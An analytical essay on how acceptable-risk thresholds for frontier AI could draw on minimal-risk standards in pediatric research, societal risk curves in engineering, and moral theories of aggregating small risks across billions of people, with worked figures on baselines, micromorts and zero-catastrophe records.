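The choice of baseline matters most when the baseline can include other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of developers' policies found that they were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

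Suppose that without AI there is a 10 in 10,000 chance each year of a certain kind of attack, and that a developer may release any model that adds no more than 1 in 10,000. With a pre-AI baseline, the limit applies to the total increase since before AI, so releases can raise the chance to 11 in 10,000 but no higher. With a post-AI baseline, the limit applies only to what each new model adds to the level the last one reached. Ten releases that each add the maximum would then all pass and double the chance of an attack to 20 in 10,000, although a single release that added as much would fail.

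Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast this with established safety-critical industries, most of which test a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline. They worry that shifting baselines could let the total risk from AI rise undetected while giving a false sense of safety. European transport regulators do use a comparative rule, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. But that rule prevents a new system from being more dangerous than the old one, whereas an AI developer with a post-AI baseline may add a little more danger with each new system.

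Like the relative reading of minimal risk, a post-AI baseline makes permission easier to get when existing risks are higher. On the relative reading, a child's dangerous surroundings raise the limit on the risk researchers may expose her to. With a post-AI baseline, dangerous models already on the market make a new model's contribution to risk look smaller. The AI version is arguably worse, because AI companies built the models that make up the baseline, while the researchers did not create the dangers around the child.

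### Comparisons with rivals

Of thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to the risk of their models relative to competitors', according to Williams and colleagues. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though some did so only implicitly.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom, and it allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Under the broader May 2025 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

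OpenAI set stricter conditions. It would lower its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

The companies' reasoning has some merit, because a company may achieve little by refusing to give a terrorist instructions that another model already provides in full. But Williams and colleagues show that the total risk stays the same only if the terrorist knows about the unsafe model and can easily switch to it, and if the two models are no more useful together than either is alone. A company would have to establish all this about a rival whose abilities and safeguards it can see only in part, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a second chatbot starts giving dangerous health advice, more people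 will receive it, whatever the first one does.

Responsibility is also a problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who moves between five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully claim that the worker would have become ill anyway, because the other owners provided no protection either. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

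*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticizes Microsoft for considering what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, because this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports comparisons with standard tools such as internet search, but opposes using every available model as a baseline, because many lack sufficient safeguards. Koessler and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse if companies also count the models they expect rivals to release. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

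### The limits of a fixed baseline

A pre-AI baseline stops this drift and fits the aim of limiting AI's overall effect on people, but it gets harder to use over time. In 2023 an analyst could observe how often criminals succeeded without capable language models, but by 2035 an analyst would have to guess how crime and computer security would have developed without those models. Defenses may also improve, partly thanks to AI, and a developer could reasonably want credit for that. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model could move to a lower safety level if defenses against biological or cyber attacks advanced.

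A fixed baseline also does not settle how much risk AI companies may add to it, or how they should divide that allowance. If the first company can use all of it, a later company gets nothing, even if it is more careful. If every company gets its own allowance, the total added risk depends on the number of companies.

Some dangers have no earlier level of risk to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, as one of them. No such system could escape before anyone built one, so the marginal risk of the first is the whole risk. The risk can look smaller only in comparison with other AI systems, and that comparison is especially misleading here. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of causing loss of control, a second model with the same chance could double the probability.

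## Adding up small risks across many people

The everyday-risk limit applies to one person at a time, no matter whose daily life sets the baseline. Suppose a procedure carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and an IRB decides that this is no more than everyday risk. The procedure then counts as minimal risk whether a study enrolls twenty people or ten million, even though it would almost certainly kill nobody in the smaller study and about a hundred people in the larger one.

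### Limits that apply to each participant

The Common Rule's definition of minimal risk doesn't mention the number of people in a study, and other definitions are similar. Under a Council of Europe protocol that *Non-beneficial pediatric research* quotes, a risk is minimal if researchers expect at most a very slight and temporary effect "on the health of the person concerned". *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, a review of the rules for doing research without consent, found twelve guidelines that define minimal risk. They share the idea that the probability and magnitude of harm should be small. Several guidelines also require, as a separate condition, that the research have important social value.

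Limits on riskier research work the same way. In human infection challenge studies, researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* discusses an upper limit on the risk to participants and treats risks to third parties as a separate question. Such a limit caps the risk to each volunteer but doesn't cap the number of volunteers who may be harmed.

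This has probably done little damage in research, because most studies are small and an IRB can still consider the total harm when it weighs risks against benefits. It matters more when somebody applies the standard to a whole population, as *Deploying triple artemisinin-based combination therapy (TACT) for malaria treatment in Africa* does. Doctors would add a third drug to the usual malaria treatment to slow the spread of resistance. Where the usual treatment still works, the third drug has no added benefit for the patient. Most of the patients would be children, so the article uses the minimal risk standard from research on children to judge the additional side effects. If the third drug killed one child in a million, the risk to each child would be tiny, but treating a hundred million children would kill about a hundred of them.

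Large numbers also make it harder to maintain a distinction that Levine and colleagues describe. Researchers may seldom if ever deliberately harm a particular subject, however great the benefit, but there are accepted ways to justify "a statistical probability of harm". With enough people, that probability becomes a near certainty that somebody will die, even though nobody can say who.

### One in a million across the world

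If an AI system gave each of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, it would kill about 8,300 people annually. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, constant exposure to a risk of this size shortens an average person's life by only about a day. Across 8.3 billion people, that adds up to nearly 23 million years of life.

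How the deaths are distributed also matters. If the system kills people independently, for example by giving bad medical advice, it will kill between 8,000 and 8,600 people in almost every year. Suppose instead that the system creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. These deaths are correlated, meaning that they happen together or not at all. Each person's risk is still one in a million, and the expected toll is still 8,300 deaths a year. But the system will almost certainly kill nobody in the next century, with about a 1 in 10,000 chance that it kills everyone.

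The ladders and the chemical plant on the island differ in the same way, except that here there is no mainland from which people could resettle. An everyday baseline cannot capture this difference, because car crashes, falls and ordinary infections kill people one at a time or in small groups. Under a limit on individual risk alone, the bad medical advice and the pandemic are equally acceptable.

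### Societal risk curves

Engineers deal with this problem by drawing a societal risk curve on an F/N diagram. For each number of deaths N, the curve shows how often per year an accident is likely to kill at least N people. A regulator draws a limit line on the same diagram, and the curve has to stay below it. The line has a base point C, which is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and a slope α, which determines how fast the acceptable frequency falls as the number of deaths rises:

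F(N) ≤ C / N^α

With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. *Flood risk evaluation*, a course text, calls this risk neutral. With a slope of 2, the same accident must be a hundred times rarer, which is risk averse.

Risk aversion has some basis in public attitudes. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) notes that people consider one crash that kills ten worse than ten crashes that each kill one. A large accident can do harm that separate deaths do not, such as by overwhelming hospitals or emptying a town, so this view is not necessarily a bias, even if every death matters equally.

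Dutch rules for nuclear installations use a slope of 2. As ANVS's *Report to the 10th Review Meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025) explains, the aim is to avoid "large-scale disruptions to society". (ANVS is the Dutch nuclear regulator.) The probability of an accident that kills at least ten people must be no more than 1 in 100,000 per year, and if the number of deaths rises by a factor of n, the probability must fall by a factor of n². An accident that kills 1,000 people kills a hundred times as many as one that kills ten, so it must be 10,000 times less likely:

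10⁻⁵ / 100² = 10⁻⁹ per year, or one in a billion

The permitted expected number of deaths therefore falls as accidents get bigger. It is one ten-thousandth of a death per year for accidents that kill ten people, and one millionth for accidents that kill 1,000.

Other regulators set different limits. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year across industries and jurisdictions, a factor of 100,000. The table gives some of the limits for an accident of this size. Where there are two limits, operators whose risk falls between them can usually proceed only if they keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

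| Limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Proposal for US rail shipments of hazardous materials | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Netherlands, nuclear installations | 10⁻⁹ | no separate limit |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |

The spread may be partly due to scope, since a limit for a country's transport network has to cover more activity than a limit for one tunnel. Even so, a frontier AI regulator who looked to other industries for a societal limit could defend almost any figure in this range. Regulators agree much more about individual risk, where many use one in a million per year, perhaps because they copied one another. Some regulators don't use frequencies at all. The Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes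 a German system that bases safety distances around industrial sites on reference accidents and leaves out larger ones, such as the collapse of a tank. A similar approach to AI could leave out the catastrophes people worry about most.

### Extending the Dutch rule to everyone

An accident that killed 8.3 billion people would kill 830 million times as many as one that killed ten. Under the Dutch rule, its probability could be no more than:

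10⁻⁵ / (8.3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²³ per year

At that rate, the average wait for the accident would be about five trillion times the age of the universe. A one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction is nearly 70 quadrillion times the limit.

The Dutch regulator never proposed this calculation, which stretches the rule too far to give a usable number. The rule applies to a single nuclear installation, whose operator must estimate how much radioactive material an accident would release and where it would go. Nobody could show that the risk from an AI system is below 10⁻²³, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis would be far greater. The rule also counts only deaths within a few weeks, so a catastrophe that took years to kill everyone might not count.

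The result also depends heavily on the slope. If the line started from the same point but had a slope of 1, the limit for killing everyone would be about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year, more than 800 million times looser than with a slope of 2. A slope of 2 reflects public aversion to accidents with many deaths, but it is little evidence of how that aversion should grow when the toll rises from a thousand to several billion.

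The extrapolation does support the weaker conclusion that a regulator who accepts one in a million as a limit on individual risk can't simply reuse that figure for extinction. Even under the risk-neutral line, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be some 80 million times over the limit. Reusing the figure would mean giving up the principle that larger accidents must be rarer.

### Whether harms to different people add up

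The simplest reason to worry about a tiny risk to everyone is that 8,300 deaths are equally bad however thinly the risk is spread. On this view, we should judge a policy by adding up its expected harms and benefits. Many philosophers object that adding can justify terrible things, because a small convenience to enough people could outweigh somebody's death.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is meant to avoid this. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We test a principle by comparing individual objections to it with individual objections to the alternatives, without adding up the objections of different people. Contractualists then have to decide whether an objection depends on the risk a person faces beforehand or on what eventually happens to somebody.

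Suppose an AI system saves everyone an hour of drudgery a week and gives everyone an independent one-in-a-million chance of death each year. Under ex ante contractualism, we compare each person's prospects before anyone knows who will die. Most people would probably value the free time more than they minded the risk, so nobody has a strong objection to the system. Frick (2015) takes this approach in *Contractualism and social risk*. Under ex post contractualism, we compare how people end up. About 8,300 people will die each year, while under a ban nobody would lose more than an hour a week, so the system is wrong on this view.

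Both views have awkward consequences. If one near-certain death among billions is enough to rule out a convenience, the ex post view seems to rule out many ordinary activities, including most road traffic. *The Luckless and the Doomed* tries to answer this objection and argues that the ex post view remains viable. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends the ex post view instead.

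One difficulty for the ex ante view is that it can favor saving the people most at risk over saving the greater number. Suppose a government can either remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from everyone in the world or save a hundred people who will otherwise certainly die. The first policy would save about 8,300 lives, but each of the hundred has a far stronger claim than anyone else. John (*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, 2014) thinks that ex ante contractualism captures our intuitions in many such cases, but that it may be impossible to reconcile it with all of them.

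*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's complaints by objective risk instead of by the risk estimated from what anyone knows. For example, a medicine might be harmless to everyone except one person with an undetected allergy, whom it would kill. As far as she knows, her risk is one in several billion, but objectively she is certain to die. On the objective view, her complaint keeps its full strength.

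These theories mostly concern scattered risks, and when applied to extinction, they can rank the pandemic as no worse than the bad medical advice. Both cause 8,300 expected deaths a year, so adding up expected deaths treats them as equally bad. The ex ante view does too, because each person faces the same one-in-a-million risk. An ex post view that discounts complaints by the probability that anybody will have them treats the medical advice as worse, because the advice is almost certain to kill someone every year and the pandemic will probably never happen. If the pandemic is worse, as many people would say, the reason must be something these views leave out, such as what humanity as a whole would lose.

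### Rights against being put at risk

Another approach starts from rights. Judith Jarvis Thomson asked whether people have a right only against being harmed by others, or also against being put at risk of harm. A right against all risk seems too strong, because anyone who lights a gas stove puts the neighbors in slightly more danger. But a right only against actual harm seems too weak, because someone could play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger without violating it, as long as the chamber turned out to be empty.

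Sven Ove Hansson answers that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations override it when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but most also benefit from driving. Frontier AI might not meet this condition for everyone. A farmer who never uses a computer would share the risk of an engineered pandemic and might get little in return.

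Hansson's condition protects that farmer better than an everyday baseline does, because a small risk still needs a justification that holds for him. But the condition doesn't limit the total number of deaths. A system that benefited every person enough could satisfy it and still kill 8,300 people a year.

Compensating victims might make it easier to defend imposing small risks on many people. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why people who engage in useful but risky practices would owe their victims compensation. A developer could perhaps pay the families of people killed by an AI's bad medical advice, but if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate.

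### Whether tiny risks can be ignored

People would not need to add up very small risks if they were entitled to ignore them. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defines a de minimis risk as one so small that a person may legitimately ignore it when making a decision. Ignoring a risk differs from accepting it. A patient who accepts a high risk of side effects because a medicine is worth it has still considered that risk, whereas she would leave a de minimis risk out of her decision. An everyday baseline becomes a de minimis threshold if a developer ignores every risk below it.

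Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, reject all such thresholds. Following the philosopher Martin Peterson, they first criticize a version that resembles an everyday baseline. It treats a man-made risk as negligible if it is no more probable than the same type of risk in nature. They object that radon, a radioactive gas, is dangerous even though it occurs naturally, and that some man-made risks have no natural counterpart.

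Hansson gives a counterexample to the idea that a risk is negligible if nobody could ever establish whether it had caused harm. He compares substances that each add half a percentage point to the risk of death. Among 1,000 people with almost no existing risk, all five or so deaths can be traced to the substance. If the existing risk is 10%, the substance still kills about five people, but their deaths can't be distinguished from random variation.

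A threshold also has to depend on population size. Peterson thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a population of 10²⁰, in which such a risk would kill about 100 million people.

Their main objection is that the threshold fails whether it is applied to each town separately or to the whole population. Suppose a chemical poses a negligible risk in each of many towns but is almost certain to kill someone in the country. If each town decides separately, they will all ignore the risk, despite the almost certain death. If the decision covers the whole population, the regulator has to consider everyone the chemical will eventually affect, as well as other chemicals that people may introduce later. No real regulator could do that, and the threshold was supposed to make decisions easier.

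They add that ignoring a risk completely can lead to plainly bad choices. For example, two playground paints might be identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the paints count as equally good, even though choosing the safer one has no downside.

Terje Aven and a colleague, Seif, defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). Smith's version of the principle replaces low probability with abnormality. Winning a lottery is improbable but not abnormal in this sense, because a win needs no special explanation. Several safety systems failing at once probably would need one. Lundgren and Stefánsson raised three objections to Smith's version in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de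 minimis Principle?* (2023), and Smith replied in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Smith's version looks risky for AI, since a catastrophe caused by a new kind of system could be highly abnormal and still be worth preventing.

Regulators cannot analyze every conceivable danger, so they need some way to decide which risks to ignore. But the dilemma is a reason not to decide this one person or one product at a time. A frontier AI developer who ignores a one-in-a-million risk because it is trivial for each user is in the same position as one of the towns.

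### Many models under one limit

The total risk also depends on whether a limit applies to each model or to all models combined. As with the ten releases under a post-AI baseline, models that each stay within a limit can exceed it together. If fifty models a year each add an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the combined risk from a year's models is about fifty in a million.

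Dutch nuclear policy deals with this by setting two limits on an individual's risk of death, which ANVS, the country's nuclear regulator, gives as 10⁻⁶ per year for a single source and 10⁻⁵ per year for all sources together. Ten sources could therefore each reach the single-source limit, but if there were twenty, some would have to stay well below it. For AI, a regulator would have to enforce the overall limit, because no company controls what its competitors release.

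Koessler and colleagues explain that US regulators of rocket launches used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old ones. An AI regulator would likewise need to make the limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control add up to an acceptable total. Otherwise a developer could make almost any danger look small by dividing it into enough categories.

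The choice of unit can also make a risk look acceptable. The Federal Railroad Administration report recommends adding up the risk of a gas shipment over the whole route rather than measuring it per kilometer. Measured per kilometer, a long route could pass while a short one failed, even if both were expected to kill the same number of people. Similarly, a chatbot might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a death per message, but if a billion people each sent it ten messages a day, it would cause three or four deaths a year.

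### The loss of future generations

Everyone who dies in the pandemic is someone alive today, but extinction would also prevent all later people from being born. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year, there would be a trillion future people. If their lives count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of about a million lives, over a hundred times the 8,300 deaths. A scattered risk that kills 8,300 people has no comparable effect, because the survivors can still have children.

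People disagree about whether those lives should count. Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the difficult moral judgments in setting a risk threshold. One principle of Dutch nuclear policy is to protect present and future generations, but in practice this means measures such as storing radioactive waste safely. The principle covers harm to people who will exist, and doesn't address whether it would be bad if future generations never existed.

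Someone who adds up harms may count each future life that extinction would prevent as a loss. This is harder for a contractualist, who compares individuals' complaints, because a person who never exists has none. But even people who give no weight to the unborn can think extinction is worse than the same number of expected deaths spread over many years, because it would end everything that people now alive hope will outlast them.

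## Mortality statistics and the size of everyday risks

For more than twenty years after HHS defined minimal risk, IRBs compared the risks of studies with those of daily life without knowing how large the risks of daily life were. A group of bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), including Wendler, then tried to measure them.

### Counting the dangers of childhood

The group had surveyed IRB chairs and found that they disagreed widely about the same procedures. According to *Ethical Issues in Research with Vulnerable Populations*, an account of this work by Wendler's department, the group suspected that the chairs relied on personal judgment because they had no systematic data. Wendler, Belsky and colleagues therefore searched existing databases for the risks that children ordinarily face (*Quantifying the Federal Minimal Risk Standard*, 2005).

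*Medical Studies and the Average American Kid* (Weiss, 2005), a Washington Post report, describes the group's search for figures. Some came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, some from sports organizations, and many from individual researchers who had spent years compiling statistics on obscure activities. To learn how often a routine test for diabetes injures people, the group found a doctor who had followed 14,000 of these tests and never published the results.

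The activities counted included car rides, playgrounds, sports, bathing and swimming. Car rides were the main cause of death, while playgrounds and sports were the main causes of injury. According to Weiss, a child's risk of an injury requiring a hospital stay or emergency room visit was as high as 1 in 250 per day. For people aged 15 to 19, the risk of dying in an accident was as high as 1 in 100,000 per day.

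The words "as high as" matter because these figures can only describe an unusually dangerous day, perhaps one with a long drive and a football game. If every day carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of accidental death, about 365 in every 100,000 teenagers would die in accidents each year. But *America's Children* (2001), a report by the Federal Interagency Forum on Child and Family Statistics, puts the 1998 death rate for this age group at about 71 per 100,000 from all causes. A daily injury risk of 1 in 250 would send the average child to the hospital about three times every two years. A summary of Weiss's article, California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees in Clinical Trials*, left out the qualification and gave 1 in 100,000 as the daily risk of accidental death. A regulator who relied on that figure would set a limit more than five times too high.

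Measuring everyday risks did not make the group more comfortable with the daily-life standard. Emanuel, who led the analysis with Wendler, told Weiss that "everyday life is not benign", and they concluded that promising parents no more than routine risk gives them a false sense of security. As one alternative, they proposed counting only the negligible risks that people run every day, such as walking to work, and leaving out dangerous pastimes such as football. In separate work, Wendler and Emanuel suggested defining a "minor increase" over minimal risk by the lives of children who face above-average but socially acceptable dangers, such as those who work on family farms. Both proposals use statistics, but someone still has to decide which activities or children to count.

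### The risk of a car trip

Wendler and colleagues estimated in 2005 that an average car trip carries a risk of about 0.06 deaths per million trips for younger children. In the NIH group's report on its survey, *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues wrote that a child who rides across town during rush hour has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury and a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Their figure for death equals 10 per million trips, more than 160 times the 2005 estimate.

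Rush hour can't explain a gap this large, even if it is more dangerous than other times. Shah and colleagues cite *America's Children*, which reports 4.6 deaths in motor vehicle traffic per 100,000 children aged 5 to 14 in 1998. If children rode across town in rush hour 250 times a year and each trip carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, 250 of every 100,000 would die each year, more than fifty times the actual rate. The 2005 estimate of 0.06 deaths per million trips fits much better. At that rate, a child would reach a risk of 4.6 in 100,000 after about 770 trips, or roughly two a day for a year.

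*America's Children* reports deaths per 100,000 children per year, and the most likely explanation is that Shah and colleagues mistook a yearly rate for the risk of one trip. They do not show their calculation, so this is only a guess.

The difference affects the conclusions of Shah and colleagues, who had asked IRB chairs about a drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. They criticized the chairs who rejected the study, arguing that it was no more dangerous than a car ride in rush hour. By the 2005 estimate, it is as dangerous as about 167 average car trips, which makes the chairs who rejected it look more reasonable.

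### How the unit changes the threshold

Even an accurate risk figure has to be stated per trip, per day or per some other unit. In *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues (2026) discuss which unit to use for studies that deliberately infect volunteers. Because a volunteer will probably join such a study only once, they suggest that a lifetime's everyday risk may be a better comparison than a day's. They put the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash in the United States at 1 in 95, which they note is close to David Resnik's proposed ceiling for research of a 1% chance of death or other serious harm.

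The table converts the American figure into other units, assuming a life of 78 years, a constant risk and two trips a day. It also gives each risk in micromorts, a unit introduced by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

| Unit | Risk of dying in a US car crash | Micromorts |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1 in 95 | 10,500 |
| Year | 1 in 7,400 | 135 |
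| Day | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.37 |
| Trip | 1 in 5.4 million | 0.18 |
| Hour of life | 1 in 65 million | 0.015 |

The roads are equally dangerous in every row, but the threshold changes when somebody compares an everyday risk over one period with a new risk over another. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system expose everyone in the world each year to as much risk as Americans face on the road. A company could describe the limit as "no more than the risk of driving" whether the regulator meant the road risk of a day, a year or a lifetime. Among 8.3 billion people, the system would be allowed to cause about 3,100 expected deaths a year if the regulator meant a day's risk, 1.1 million if it meant a year's, and 87 million if it meant a lifetime's.

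The obvious solution is to compare the yearly risk from AI with the yearly risk from everyday life. The argument for using a lifetime's risk may work for a volunteer who is infected once, but most AI systems impose risk for as long as people use them, so if the everyday risk covers a lifetime, the AI risk should too. It is unclear what period to use for open-weight models, because a developer releases the model once but people can keep copies indefinitely.

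The choice of unit can decide whether a study counts as minimal risk. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues report an estimate by Nir Eyal and Wendler that a study infecting volunteers with the COVID-19 virus would now carry a risk of death of about 1 in 540,000, or 1.9 micromorts. Eyal and Wendler argue that this fits several official definitions of minimal risk. It is lower than the risk Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues give for an ordinary car ride, which is up to 1 in 300,000, but it is about five times the average day's road risk in the table and ten times the average trip's. The 1 in 300,000 figure is evidently for a dangerous ride. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues also call it the daily risk, but someone facing that risk every day for 78 years would have about a 1 in 11 chance of dying in a crash, not 1 in 95.

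Giving every risk in micromorts per year makes such mistakes easier to notice. *Drugs have risks, but so does life, study notes* (Landers, 2007) reports a comparison by researchers in Boston. Converted into micromorts per year, their estimates were 110 for traveling by car, 104 for a 50-year-old man taking daily aspirin, and 4,500 for riding a motorcycle. Landers also quotes Ellen Peters, who studies how people understand numbers and advises keeping denominators and time spans the same. Even then, a yearly rate can be misleading for something people do only briefly, such as climbing in the Himalayas, which comes out at 130,000 micromorts per year.

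Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, or one micromort. An average American reaches that limit in less than three days of exposure to traffic, so it is far below everyday risk. A limit based on road deaths would be looser, but it would again depend on whose daily life sets the baseline. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues put the risk of dying on the road in the United Kingdom at about 1 in 40,000 for 2019, or 25 micromorts a year, which is less than a fifth of the American figure.

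### Comparing harms of different kinds

Micromorts count only deaths, but most research procedures are much more likely to cause pain, bleeding or infection. An IRB then has to decide whether, for example, an inflamed vein is worse than a broken bone. Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (2010), developed a method for such comparisons, called the systematic evaluation of research risks. It has four steps:

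1. List the harms that the procedure could cause.
2. Assign each harm to one of seven levels of severity.
3. Estimate how likely each harm is.
4. Compare each likelihood with that of an equally severe harm from an acceptable everyday activity.

The procedure passes if no harm is more likely than its everyday counterpart. The seven levels run from negligible to catastrophic. Rid and colleagues began with five levels and revised the scale after consulting 43 experts and presenting it at several meetings. They do not think there is a correct number of levels.

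They tried the method on allergy skin tests, in which a doctor pricks the skin with substances that may cause a reaction, and on liver biopsies, in which a doctor takes a sample of the liver with a needle. The table gives some of their estimates, all per 100,000.

| Level of harm | Daily life | Allergy skin test | Liver biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Bruise: 100,000 | Brief pain: 100,000 | Brief pain: 100,000 |
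| Small | Common cold: 22,000 | Mild general reaction: 11–30 | Anxiety: 31,000 |
| Moderate | Fracture or dislocation in a surfing contest: 70 | Moderate or severe general reaction: 2–5 | Bleeding that requires a transfusion: 160–733 |
| Significant | Torn knee ligament at sports practice: 8 | Included in the row above | Bleeding that requires surgery or a similar procedure: 67 |
| Major | Loss of a finger in a day of service work: 0.008 | None listed | None listed |
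| Severe | Paraplegia from a day of skiing: 0.03 | None listed | None listed |
| Catastrophic | Death on a riskier car trip: 0.2 | About 0 (one reported case) | 0–40 |

The skin test passes at every level, so Rid and colleagues conclude that it is minimal risk. IRB chairs had disagreed about this test, and many had rated it as more than minimal risk. The biopsy clearly fails. Bleeding that requires surgery or a similar procedure is more than eight times as likely as a torn ligament, and the upper estimate of the risk of death is 200 times that of the car trip.

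If two committees reach different verdicts on the skin test, the method helps them check whether they disagree about how bad a reaction is, how often it happens, or which everyday activity to compare it with. It doesn't resolve disagreements about the activity. Rid and colleagues chose driving and sports partly because people may reasonably take these risks for others' benefit, for example by driving to a charity event or playing in a charity basketball game. This partly answers Wendler's own objection that everyday risks benefit the people who take them.

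Still, the daily-life column combines a surfing contest, a sports practice, a day of skiing and a shift at work, which no one person would do in a day. Its risk of death is 2 micromorts, taken from a "riskier" car trip for adolescents and adults, and is over thirty times the 2005 estimate for younger children on an average trip. The biopsy would fail with almost any choice of activities, but the skin test's result depends more on that choice. If the comparison figure for significant harm were 4 per 100,000 instead of 8, the skin test's upper estimate for a severe reaction would exceed it.

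Another problem is that the last step compares harms one at a time. A procedure could carry ten different significant harms, each with a likelihood of 7 per 100,000, and none would exceed the 8 per 100,000 for a torn ligament. But together they would be almost nine times as likely as a torn ligament. Rid and colleagues note that the skin test's harms are no more numerous than those of daily life, but they give no rule for adding harms up.

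The scale would need to change for AI. Its top level includes the death of one person, so a fatal accident and a pandemic would get the same rating. Rid and colleagues also cut off their graphs at 1 in 100 million, because they assume smaller probabilities are unlikely to affect anyone's judgment. That cutoff is reasonable for a study with a few hundred participants, but if everyone in the world independently faced a 1 in 100 million risk of death, about 83 people would be expected to die.

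### What a record without catastrophes can show

The bigger difficulty for AI is estimating how likely each harm is. The British figure of 1 in 40,000 corresponds to roughly 1,700 road deaths in a year. Chance alone would usually change a count that large by only a few percent, so the risk is well known. An AI catastrophe that kills most people has never happened, so there is no count from which to estimate its likelihood.

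A record of zero events does contain some information. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is p each year, independently of other years. The probability of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, we look for the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show in this way that the annual risk is below one in a million, we would need about three million years without a catastrophe, roughly ten times as long as our species has existed. A century without one would only show that the risk is below about 3% per year. After four years without one, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the annual risk.

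Medical research has the same problem on a smaller scale. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite a review of 276 studies in which researchers deliberately infected more than 15,000 volunteers between 1980 and 2021, with no reported deaths. This is reassuring, but the risk of death could still be as high as about 1 in 5,000, or 200 micromorts, which is more than an average American's yearly risk on the road. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 300,000 would take about 900,000 volunteers and no deaths. Rid and colleagues provisionally classify evidence as strong if it includes more than 1,000 observations. That may be enough to estimate the risk of broken bones, but 1,000 procedures without a death are compatible with a risk as high as 300 deaths per 100,000, which is 1,500 times the risk in their car-trip comparison.

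A developer can't get around this by counting messages instead of years. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 billion messages a day. After 100 days without a catastrophe, it has handled a trillion, so the upper bound on the risk is 3 in a trillion per message. At another 10 billion messages, the upper bound for the next day is 3%, the same as we would get by counting days.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but years without a catastrophe from weaker models are weak evidence about the risk from stronger ones. The record arguably deserves even less weight as evidence about human extinction, because anyone alive to check it will find that humanity has survived.

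Some AI risks are common enough to measure by counting cases. Researchers can count crashes involving driverless cars and could in principle count injuries from bad medical advice given by AI. Statistics on everyday risks are as useful for these risks as they are for drugs.

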